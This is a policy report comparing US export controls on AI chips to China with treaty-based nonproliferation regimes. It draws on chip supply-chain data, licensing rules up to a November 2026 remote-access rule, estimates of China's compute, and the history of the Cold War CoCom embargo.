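# Denying AI to a rival or binding every state: export controls and nonproliferation regimes for advanced AI

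## Two kinds of technology control

States have two ways to keep a dangerous technology in few hands. A state, alone or with its allies, can refuse to sell the technology to a competitor while continuing to build it at home. Or states can agree on limits that apply to all of them, including the one furthest ahead. The United States has taken the first approach to artificial intelligence (AI), restricting exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022. As of April 2026, treaties that would limit every state were still at the stage of concepts and early negotiation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026).

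In this report, the leader is the state ahead in a technology, and the rival is its strongest competitor. For AI in 2026, the leader is the United States and the rival is China. Everyone else is a third party, including other governments, companies and terrorist groups.

Much of the worry concerns systems that nobody has built yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Superintelligence is AI far beyond that level. A government can want controls without expecting either. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology and China in the Biden White House, said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren’t Working* (2026) that officials wanted the chip rules because they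 thought models would probably keep getting stronger, and stronger models would matter in military logistics, battlefield decisions and cyberattacks.

### Why chips are the point of control

Developers train an AI model by running a huge number of arithmetic operations on a large body of data to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training compute is the number of those operations, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Using more training compute and more data has so far tended to produce a more capable model. The largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, as cited by the law blog Inside Privacy in *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. Ansari estimates that training compute has doubled about every six months, growing by a factor of 350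 million over 13 years.

Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations a second. At 40% of that speed, a fairly ordinary rate in practice, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 30,000 H100s a hundred days. The H100 sold for $34,000 at its release, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, so the chips alone would cost about a billion dollars.

A purchase like that is hard to hide. In Ansari's terms, compute is detectable because training needs physical infrastructure and a lot of electricity, excludable because a seller can withhold chips, and quantifiable because the number of operations is a measurable proxy for what a model can do. Data and algorithms lack this combination, and so do finished models, whose weights are only a file. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run or alter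 the model, and nobody can recall the copies. Sebastian Mallaby, who hosted McGuire on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast, pointed out that users can strip the safeguards from such a model. Its developer also cannot cut off an attacker's access, the way Anthropic did when it found its model Claude in use in a cyberattack in Mexico.

Only a few companies design and make the chips. The best-known designers are Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States and Huawei in China. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and Nvidia accounted for about half of the units and two thirds of the computing capacity. The American designers rely on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make their chips. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC accounted for roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chip fabrication in 2025.

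In a step called advanced packaging, TSMC also joins each processor to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Packaging and memory were scarcer in 2025 than the processors. The four American designers used over 90% of the world's supply of both, but only about 12% of the output of advanced processors.

TSMC and the memory makers depend on the firms that build their machines. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print features smaller than a virus onto silicon. According to McGuire, five companies make the vast majority of advanced chipmaking equipment: ASML, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States. Huawei has no access to TSMC and relies on a separate manufacturing chain. Its chips made up roughly 6% of the 2025 total.

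Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has between 6 and 59, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Controls can also leave ordinary electronics alone, since only about one chip in 400,000 is a state-of-the-art AI chip. Stockpiling would not help a buyer for long. Epoch AI found that developers stop using a leading chip to train frontier models after a median of 3.9 years.

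All this holds only while frontier AI needs vast numbers of chips that few firms can make. Belfield concedes that significant improvements in algorithms, or in training across many sites, would weaken the case for basing institutions on chips. Ansari adds that the period in which chipmaking stays this concentrated is shrinking, and that some of the hardware needed to verify compliance with a treaty is still years from deployment.

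### Four questions

Two sets of trade rules can look alike, down to the list of forbidden goods, and serve quite different purposes. Four questions separate them:

1. Who has to obey the restriction?
2. Who is the target?
3. What does a state that forgoes the technology receive in return?
4. What would end the restriction?

A **denial-based control** is a restriction that one state or bloc places on what a chosen competitor may obtain, without accepting a matching limit itself. The suppliers obey the restriction, give the competitor nothing in return, and decide when it ends.

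A **universal nonproliferation regime** is an agreement that any state may join, even if some have not. It limits who may build a dangerous technology and places obligations on the leading state too, though not always equal ones. The rules bind the regime's own members and target the technology, regardless of who wants to build it. Members that abstain typically get peaceful use of the technology and some assurance that their neighbours are abstaining too. A state that faces trade restrictions under the regime can get them lifted through its own conduct.

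The Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc is one of the purest historical cases of denial. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated it through a committee known as CoCom, which rested on no treaty, as Galeev and Sastry note in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. The U.S. Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act (1951) named the Soviet Union and "all countries under its domination" among the targets, and covered arms, atomic materials, petroleum and goods of strategic value. It ended American aid to any country that knowingly let such goods through, though the president could make some exceptions. The United States accepted no limit on its own arsenal, and the Act's opening lines call for "maximum national strength".

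The Act let a country that had lost its aid recover it by tightening its export controls. It set no conditions that the Soviet Union could meet in return for any benefit.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, takes nearly the opposite approach. It names no enemy and requires every member to declare and destroy its chemical weapons and the plants that produce them, so the states with the largest stockpiles follow the same rule as those with none. According to Rautenbach and Kumar's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, members benefit because inspectors verify that the others have disarmed, and because members may not maintain restrictions among themselves that would impede trade in chemicals for industry, farming, research or medicine. The OPCW, which carries out the treaty, counts 193 member states and four states outside it.

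### Export controls inside a treaty

Those four states face strict export controls. Members may not ship them sarin, ricin or anything else on the treaty's first schedule of chemicals. Since April 2000 the ban has also covered the second schedule, which includes thiodiglycol, a chemical used in textile dyeing. For the third schedule, which covers bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene, the exporting state must obtain a certificate of peaceful use from the buying state. Customs officers enforce these controls much as they enforced the CoCom lists. But a state can end the ban on it by joining the treaty and giving up chemical weapons, as its suppliers have already done.

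The 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) has a similar clause. No member may supply fissile material, or the special equipment for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under international inspection. Yet the NPT lets the five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967 keep their weapons. It still counts as a universal regime because any state may join and the five have duties too, and a definition that required equal treatment would exclude the most important example.

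The Wassenaar Arrangement, which succeeded CoCom in 1996, fits neither definition. It also works through lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but the Arms Control Association notes that, unlike CoCom, it does not target any region or group of states, though members may single out "states of concern". *Export Control and Emerging Technology in the Context of Strategic Competition* (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2022) describes the same shift in multilateral export controls generally after CoCom ended in 1994, and the peace research institute SIPRI calls the controls agreed in such groups "country-agnostic". Dropping the named enemy is not enough to make Wassenaar a nonproliferation regime, because it is still a group of 42 suppliers that does not include China and offers non-members nothing in return for restraint.

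For AI, the most revealing question about a restriction is what would end it. Some trade measures aim to change another state's behaviour. The New Paradigms Forum's *Export Controls and National Security Strategy in the 21st Century* calls these "pressures", and they can end when the target does what the other side wants. The American chip controls have a different stated purpose, which McGuire describes as keeping "as large of a lead as possible" over China in AI. The Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* traces much the same formula to speeches that Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, gave in the autumn of 2022. If the purpose is a lead, no promise or inspection that China could offer would satisfy it, though Washington can relax the rules at its own discretion, as it partly did in 2025.

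The same controls could also be used to enforce shared safety rules. Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which members would export state-of-the-art AI chips only to states that an international agency had found in compliance with its safety rules. Members would follow the same rules, and a state that failed could regain access by complying later. As written, the agreement would turn a denial-based control into something like the NPT. But Belfield expects American allies to build the agency without China, at least at first, because of hostility between the two powers, Chinese objections to the chip controls and fear of espionage. If the rival could never realistically join, the agreement would still work as denial, even if its stated purpose were safety.

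### How far a regime binds the leader

Universal regimes differ most in what they ask of the state in front, and there are roughly three degrees.

Equal limits require the leader to give up the same things as every other state, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. They are the easiest to defend to a rival but the most demanding for a leader, which has to give up an advantage it already holds.

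In a two-tier system with duties on the top tier, some states keep the technology but take on obligations in exchange. Under the NPT, the five nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons to anyone or help states without them build their own. They must also pursue negotiations in good faith toward disarmament. The treaty sets no deadline for those negotiations, requires inspections only of the states without weapons, and gives each of the five a veto over amendments. Belfield acknowledges that a similar agreement on chips would draw a long-standing complaint about the NPT, that it unfairly divides states into those that may hold a dangerous capability and those that may not. The effect on the rival would depend largely on which tier it joined.

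The loosest degree is a promise without enforcement. Wassenaar members exchange information voluntarily, and one member may approve a sale that another has refused. The Arms Control Association reports that in the early years a few members consistently declined to take full part in the exchanges on dual-use goods. The NPT's disarmament clause is nearly as loose, even though the treaty is binding. A leading state can therefore accept firm duties on what it exports and much softer ones on what it keeps, so a rival deciding whether to sign would have reason to read the clauses separately.

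Mallaby and McGuire disagree over which kind of control suits AI. Mallaby thinks that Washington had a choice in 2022 between treating China as the threat and enlisting its help to keep powerful AI from terrorists and rogue states, and that denying China chips ruled out that help. He proposes that the two powers agree to restrict dangerous open-weight models, then supply AI to other countries on condition that they do the same. McGuire answers that officials considered joint management and judged it far riskier than a large American lead, partly because they did not expect China to cooperate in good faith. But he accepts that no government wants models that make biological weapons easy to build in circulation, and that competitors may be able to cooperate to some extent on safety.

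Their dispute is about three questions. Why would a lasting limit on advanced AI need to include the rival, if the leader is ahead and its allies control the supply chain? What could the leader offer that would make the rival better off joining than staying out? And do the present chip controls make such an agreement more likely, by giving the United States something to trade, or less likely, by leading China to do without American chips and to distrust American offers?

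## How the American chip controls work and what they have done

Anyone who wants to ship a restricted AI chip to China needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the US Commerce Department. The controls BIS has built since 2022 have five parts: performance thresholds that determine which chips are restricted, licences, a rule that covers chips made abroad, restrictions on chipmaking machines and, since November 2026, a restriction on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

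BIS issued the first rules on October 7, 2022, and tightened them a year later. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration added the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered worldwide licensing system, which the Trump administration declined to enforce. According to the law firm Pillsbury, President Trump announced on December 8, 2025 that Nvidia could sell China its H200, a chip one generation behind its best, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government. BIS implemented the decision on January 15, 2026.

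### Thresholds and licences

The main threshold applies to a chip's total processing performance (TPP). TPP is the number of operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000.

Chip designers can build right up to a limit of this kind, and Nvidia did so twice. The 2022 thresholds combined arithmetic speed with the speed of the links between chips. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated about as fast as its A100 and H100 but had slower links. Chinese customers bought roughly 237,000 of them before BIS restricted them in October 2023. Nvidia's next product for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic power but very fast memory,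 which suits it to inference (running a finished model for users). According to ChinaTalk, it is arguably better at inference than an H100. China had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April 2025, when Washington stopped the sales for a few months. Limiting arithmetic speed therefore hampered Chinese companies much more in training models than in running them.

A chip above the threshold can still go to China if BIS grants a licence. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial, under which officials refuse by default, to case-by-case review, provided that their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that no American customer will wait longer as a result, and that shipments to China will not exceed half of the American shipments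 of the same product. The buyer must screen anyone who will use the chips remotely, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) points out that this testing brings chips made in Taiwan into the United States, where the government can collect its 25% as a tariff.

Faster chips still face a presumption of denial, as does any shipment to a Chinese company's premises outside China. A Chinese company could therefore find it easier to get H200s for a data centre in Beijing than for one in Malaysia.

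### Foreign-made chips and the machines behind them

Nvidia's chips come from TSMC's factories in Taiwan, so a law that covered only goods leaving the United States would miss most of them. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to products made abroad if their makers used certain American technology or equipment. McGuire explained on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast that the first Trump administration used the rule in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC. The Biden administration then expanded it from a ban on one company to a ban on certain chips for a whole country. According to McGuire, every advanced chip factory needs American tools, so the rule covers chips from designers of any nationality.

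A Chinese company could still order chips through a designer in another country. BIS therefore requires chip factories and packagers to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted data-centre chip unless they can show otherwise or BIS has approved the designer. The November 2026 rule leaves them fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer or its parent company comes from a country for which exporters need a licence.

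The October 2022 rules also restricted the equipment for making advanced chips, to make it harder for China to develop its own. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *Blocking China’s Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, describes a Chinese strategy of buying American AI chips for now while developing Chinese replacements as soon as possible. A ban on chips alone would have left the second part of that strategy intact, and even given Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Japan and the Netherlands, home to the other big makers of such equipment, announced their own controls in March 2023.

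In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory and added two more foreign direct product rules, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. McGuire complained in 2026 that the second Trump administration had not updated the controls on machines, though the Biden administration had revised them regularly.

### The rule of November 2026

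These controls did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips. BIS issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network is not an export, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). McGuire said early in 2026 that the Chinese developer DeepSeek could legally train its next model entirely on the cloud services of Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

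BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since November 19, narrows that opening. An exporter now needs a licence to send the chips to any data centre, in any country, that it knows will provide a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The ultimate parent company's headquarters also counts, so a Singaporean subsidiary of a Chinese company gets no exemption. BIS placed this condition on exports of the chips and did not declare that renting is itself an export. (The text uses "Super Intelligence", a term that an executive order imposed on federal agencies, to mean ordinary AI.)

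The condition stays with the chips after the sale. A data centre that takes on a large Chinese customer years later must get a licence, even if its owner had no part in the original export, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Data centres that already had such customers got 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS will review applications case by case. It exempted the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, saying they do not pose the same threat.

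"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 750 H100s. With that many chips, the run of 10^26 FLOP from the previous section would take about eleven years instead of a hundred days. BIS did not explain the figure in those terms, but a low threshold makes sense if customers can divide their work. Tang and Tran report that experts convened by the Institute for Security and Technology had warned that if a developer could split a job across ten clusters, the threshold would have to be ten times lower than the size of job that officials wanted to catch. The rule also treats data centres that pool their resources over a network as a single data centre. A customer that rented small amounts from many unconnected providers might still stay below the threshold, though it would have trouble using them as a single machine.

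The second half of the rule covers five countries that BIS considers unusually likely to let chips reach China: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exports of advanced chips to them now need a licence unless the buyer's ultimate parent is American. In that case, the companies involved must file monthly reports instead, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The commerce secretary can add countries to the list. Governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or a worse status under American export law.

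The rule's stated purpose is to keep Chinese companies from using American chips to train advanced models, which BIS fears could help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, espionage and disinformation. But the rule applies based on where the customer is headquartered, so it covers a Chinese company that wants a large cluster abroad to forecast the weather, while an American company may train a model with any of the dangerous abilities on BIS's list without asking anyone's permission.

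We can now answer the four questions from the previous section. Exporters, chip factories and data-centre owners around the world must obey the rule. It targets companies by nationality. Those companies get nothing for complying, and the rule includes no conditions that China could meet to end it. The rule doesn't limit what American developers build, and it even removes the Diffusion Rule's control on exporting model weights, which would have applied to American laboratories.

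BIS can still bargain over its rules. After Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in late 2025, BIS suspended a related measure, the Affiliates Rule, for a year, and China suspended its new export controls on rare earths, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). This exchange did not cover either side's conduct in AI.

The rule may leave a large gap, because it applies to chips shipped to data centres overseas, and a Chinese customer can rent time on a machine in Virginia without any such shipment. Tang and Tran describe domestic data centres as the harder legal case. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives had passed by early 2026, would give BIS clearer authority over them.

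### How much computing power China has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, tried to count each source separately. It measured chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by that of an H100.

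| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

The total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents that the leading designers had shipped. Without the rented chips, which are in other countries, the share falls to 9%, close to Epoch AI's figure. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on what Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, also came to about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk considers it reliable only to within a factor of ten.

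Other counts differ a good deal. In CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, Barath Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, a ratio of only three to one. But Harithas counted chips without adjusting for their power, and the American ones are better. Harithas also used a higher figure for China's purchases of A800s and H800s, 790,000, which is more than three times ChinaTalk's number.

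The contrast is starker for single companies and sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as ChinaTalk finds in all of China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

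#### Smuggling

Nobody observes smuggling directly, so researchers estimate it with simulations. They assign a range of plausible values to each unknown, such as the size of a typical illegal shipment, draw from those ranges many thousands of times and look at the spread of the totals. Epoch AI's central estimate through 2025 is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's compute, with a range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's estimate is lower, but so uncertain that a single news story raised its figure for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. The story was about a reported plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell China $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips.

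Trade statistics provide an independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap of about $3 billion consistent with chip smuggling. Smuggling would also help explain why Malaysia is on the November list.

#### Renting

ChinaTalk's largest category is also its least certain. The main item is a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that the American company Oracle runs for ByteDance, TikTok's owner. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in Southeast Asia. The four big American cloud companies would not tell ChinaTalk what share of their computing power serves Chinese customers.

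ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use this pool for large training runs, because of delays in sending data over long distances. Those delays are a good reason not to spread one run over many countries, but they matter much less for a run inside one large foreign data centre. If BIS enforces the November rule, more than a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's total would depend on American licences. But Tang and Tran expect tighter cloud rules to push customers towards smuggled hardware or providers outside American reach.

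### What Huawei can make

The controls on chipmaking machines and memory have kept the output of Huawei, the largest Chinese chip designer, far below American levels. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. McGuire reached about the same number using what he called the most generous assumptions.

Huawei's computing output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei gets no foreign memory. Epoch AI projects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which together make a gap of about a hundred to one. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China could supply, its output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's.

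Of the two parts of that calculation, Chinese memory production is growing fast from a very low base, while Huawei's chips are falling further behind Nvidia's because its manufacturers are limited to older processes. McGuire estimated Huawei's best chip at about a fifth of the performance of Nvidia's best in 2026 and, based on Huawei's published plans, a seventeenth in 2028.

Huawei's chips have some use for training. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* takes this claim seriously enough to examine it in detail. A developer can do a lot with inferior chips if it has enough of them, but Huawei has difficulty making enough.

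### The gap between the best models

China's models are much closer to the frontier than its chips are. Alvin Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, puts the gap in models at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14, and attributes the figures to "recent market data" without describing a method. Mallaby, after a trip to China in 2026, gave an informed impression, rather than a measurement, of three to six months. McGuire found the gap hard to state exactly.

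Others measure the gap in points, by comparing scores on the same day. The web dashboard *US vs China* cites Stanford University's *AI Index 2026* for a difference of 2.7 percentage points between the top American and Chinese models, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 points in early 2023. The gap in months is the time a Chinese model takes to reach a score that an American one has already reached. It may not shrink along with the gap in points, because a few points near the top of a test can take a long time to gain. Both measures leave out models that laboratories have not released.

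Copying may explain part of the closeness. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. According to McGuire and Mallaby, an American laboratory pays physicists with doctorates to write problems and solutions, while a follower can collect similar material by querying the finished model. Distillation also needs less compute. It does not replace the rest of training, however, or supply the chips that a company needs to serve its users.

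Graylin doubts that copying explains most of China's progress. Researchers in China publish more than 40% of the world's AI papers, and laboratories everywhere, including American ones, distil each other's models. These facts show that China could make progress on its own, but neither side of the argument has measured how much of its progress came that way.

### What the controls caused

China would have trailed the United States in computing power even without export controls. Its six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI, by Epoch AI's estimate, so they have less money for chips. Five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute, which reflects their wealth as much as American export controls. Chinese chips also have worse software. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes it as buggy, unstable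 and badly documented, problems that better hardware would not fix.

China was trying to make its own chips long before the 2022 controls. Beijing announced more than $100 billion in subsidies for the industry in 2014, and its *Made in China 2025* plan, published the following year, called for replacing imported chips. Graylin argues that the controls accelerated this effort, which may well be right.

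The controls changed what Chinese companies could buy, and there is good evidence of what they would have bought otherwise. Allen reports that Georgetown University researchers examined 21,088 Chinese military procurement contracts from 2020 and found that every purchase of AI chips specified an American product. If even the military preferred Nvidia, commercial laboratories would surely have kept buying it too. They have since paid smugglers and rented clusters in Malaysia, both expensive ways to get what they could once buy openly. According to McGuire, DeepSeek and Alibaba both say they are short of compute. Huawei's two worst bottlenecks are memory and manufacturing, both of which the controls were designed to restrict.

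Since early 2026 Beijing has caused some of the shortage. Tang and Tran cite estimates that the January rule would let China buy just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips its own factories were likely to make that year. But the Chinese government required companies to get approval for each purchase and reportedly made some of them also buy Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30. Graylin, writing some months after the rule, cites remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, suggesting that none had been sold.

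The effect on models is much harder to establish. Graylin observes that the gap narrowed while Washington was tightening the controls, and concludes that denying chips cannot preserve a lead. The timing is evidence against the controls, but it is not conclusive, because the A800 and H800 stayed legal for a year after the first rules, renting chips was legal until November 2026, and smuggling continued throughout. McGuire thinks that without the controls China would have built some of the largest data centres in the world. On that view, the gap would have closed completely or reversed. The record is consistent with the controls having delayed Chinese developers by many months or by very few. I am confident only about the effect on hardware.

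### Why the effect may grow

McGuire defends the policy mainly on the grounds that its effect should grow over time. DeepSeek's success in January 2025 did not surprise him, because a laboratory could then build a good model with a fairly modest number of chips. But each new frontier model needs more computing power than the last, so a tolerable shortage becomes crippling as training runs grow. McGuire thinks that by 2027 or 2028 China may not have enough compute in the country to finish a frontier training run in a reasonable time, unless the United States sells it more.

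Rough arithmetic makes the claim plausible. When Harithas wrote, the largest American training clusters had about 100,000 chips, and China could match them by gathering its scattered supply in one place. If training compute keeps doubling every six months, as Ansari estimates it has, a run of the same length two years later would need the equivalent of 1.6 million such chips, almost all that ChinaTalk counts in China. Harithas expects chip supply to constrain China somewhat later, around 2030, when a single model might need millions of chips.

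The forecast depends on three things that could change. China's stock of chips is growing, though more slowly than America's. Chinese researchers have a strong incentive to look for methods that need less compute. And the US government could relax the rules again. According to CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exports of three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

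McGuire's argument also applies only to the frontier. He has heard private estimates that DeepSeek's model cost about $500 million in total, which is well above the company's own figure but still an amount any state-backed effort could afford. A growing shortage of chips can prevent China from matching the newest American model while still allowing it to build one as capable as last year's.

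## What the Cold War embargo on the Soviet bloc achieved

The CoCom embargo lasted 45 years. The Soviet Union trailed the West in computing by years throughout the 1970s and 1980s, but historians disagree about how much the embargo contributed to that gap.

### How CoCom worked

CoCom's members were the United States, most of its NATO allies, Japan and, from 1989, Australia. Their officials met in Paris to negotiate lists of goods that no member would sell freely to the Soviet bloc. The committee operated discreetly, partly because European governments did not want to discriminate openly against Soviet trade (Michael Mastanduno, *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, *Texas National Security Review*, 2025).

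CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, so any member could block another government's request for a one-time exception to sell a listed item for civilian use. In 1972 a Japanese firm suggested that the prime minister, Tanaka Kakuei, take computers to Beijing as gifts. Tanaka's government liked the idea but could not get CoCom to approve it, according to *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025).

The number of exceptions rose and fell with politics. During the détente of the 1970s, members requested thousands a year. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, members agreed to stop requesting exceptions for the Soviet Union.

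The allies never fully agreed on what the embargo was for. European governments generally wanted to limit it to goods of direct military use. American officials were sometimes tempted by economic warfare, which aims to weaken the whole economy behind an army. Wallerstein and Snyder's *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy* traces how American policy shifted. In 1962 Congress let the president also block exports that could build up a hostile country's "military or economic potential". In 1969 it told officials to give more weight to trade. The Bucy report, written by a Pentagon task force in 1976, recommended shifting controls from finished products to know-how, key equipment and complete factories. It even favoured controls on ordinary commercial computers, on the grounds that using them would prepare Soviet society to exploit advanced technology.

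### Soviet computers under the embargo

CoCom began to control computer exports in 1958. American officials feared that communist states would use computers to design nuclear warheads and aim missiles. The Soviet Union then had its own computer industry, which *Minding the Gap*, a history thesis (Cappiello 2010), describes as a real challenge to the West. In 1967 Washington began to license production lines for low-performance computers in Eastern Europe. Within months, the Soviet leadership decided to import and copy Western machines, and diverted money from original research at home.

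The Ryad series of large computers was modeled on IBM's System/360 and System/370, and two of the main Soviet minicomputers were modeled on the American PDP-11. Soviet engineers copied Intel's 8080A processor so closely that they called their version the KR580IK80A. Copying gave them proven designs and American software, but they could start only once the original existed. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated the resulting lag by comparing when each country first delivered equivalent civilian products.

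| Technology | Soviet lag in the mid-1980s |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| 16-bit minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Large computers | 7–8 years |
| High-performance magnetic disks | About 10 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years (first American delivery in 1976, no Soviet equivalent yet) |

These dates overstate Soviet progress because they don't account for quality or quantity. Companies outside the communist world shipped over 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was between a hundred and a thousand times smaller.

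Theft helped the Soviet Union keep up. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes two programmes. In one, the commission that oversaw weapons development collected requests from 12 industrial ministries for Western documents and single pieces of equipment, then assigned these requests mainly to the intelligence services. In the other, the trade ministry and the intelligence services bought equipment in bulk for production lines, often using dummy firms and false paperwork. Over about ten years, Soviet buyers acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of Western chipmaking equipment. The Western lead in microelectronics shrank from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in 1985, and the Pentagon attributed much of this change to these machines.

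Obtaining foreign technology did not ensure that the Soviet Union could use it well. Galeev and Sastry found that Soviet organisations bid against each other, so a truck factory, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all pursue the same IBM computer. According to the CIA, a Japanese company sold the Soviet Union a complete factory for plated-wire memory, a rugged and very expensive kind of storage, and handed it over in Yerevan in December 1976. The company stopped making plated-wire memory that year. The factory was designed to produce 120 million bits a year but produced fewer than eight million in its first 18 months because the quality of Soviet metals was too poor.

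### How much of the gap CoCom explains

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) draws three lessons from CoCom for today's controls on China: the rival gets much of the technology anyway, control lists grow until enforcement suffers, and controls cause trouble between allies even when conditions favour cooperation.

They argue that the Soviet Union had more trouble using Western technology than obtaining it. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas, and a new process could make them miss one. Managers at one chemical plant made British suppliers rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three counterclockwise turns. In 1985, the CIA listed central planning, secrecy, weak incentives and poor coordination between designers and factories among the causes of the Soviet lag in computing, but not Western export controls. In *U.S. sensitive technology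 export controls toward China*, Levin, Hsu and Cho (2023) also blame mainly the Soviet system, noting that the gap did not close after Washington relaxed its controls in 1969.

Others give CoCom more credit. Galeev and Sastry conclude that it worked for practical purposes. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno consider authoritative, judged that it was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military development. The Pentagon cited evidence from the Soviet side that collectors met only about a third of the weapons ministries' requests each year. Company security and counterintelligence also hindered the collectors, so export controls alone do not explain the shortfall.

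Even if the gap never closed, it may have narrowed. According to the Pentagon, the American lead in microelectronics roughly halved in a period when CoCom's enforcement was weak, largely because the Soviets obtained machines that the embargo should have stopped. Tighter enforcement would probably have kept Soviet chipmakers further behind, but it is hard to say how much further because American officials disagreed about the size of the gap. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Pentagon's export controls, put the American lead in electronics at about two to five years and credited the controls with part of it. The Pentagon's later figure for the mid-1970s was at least twice as large.

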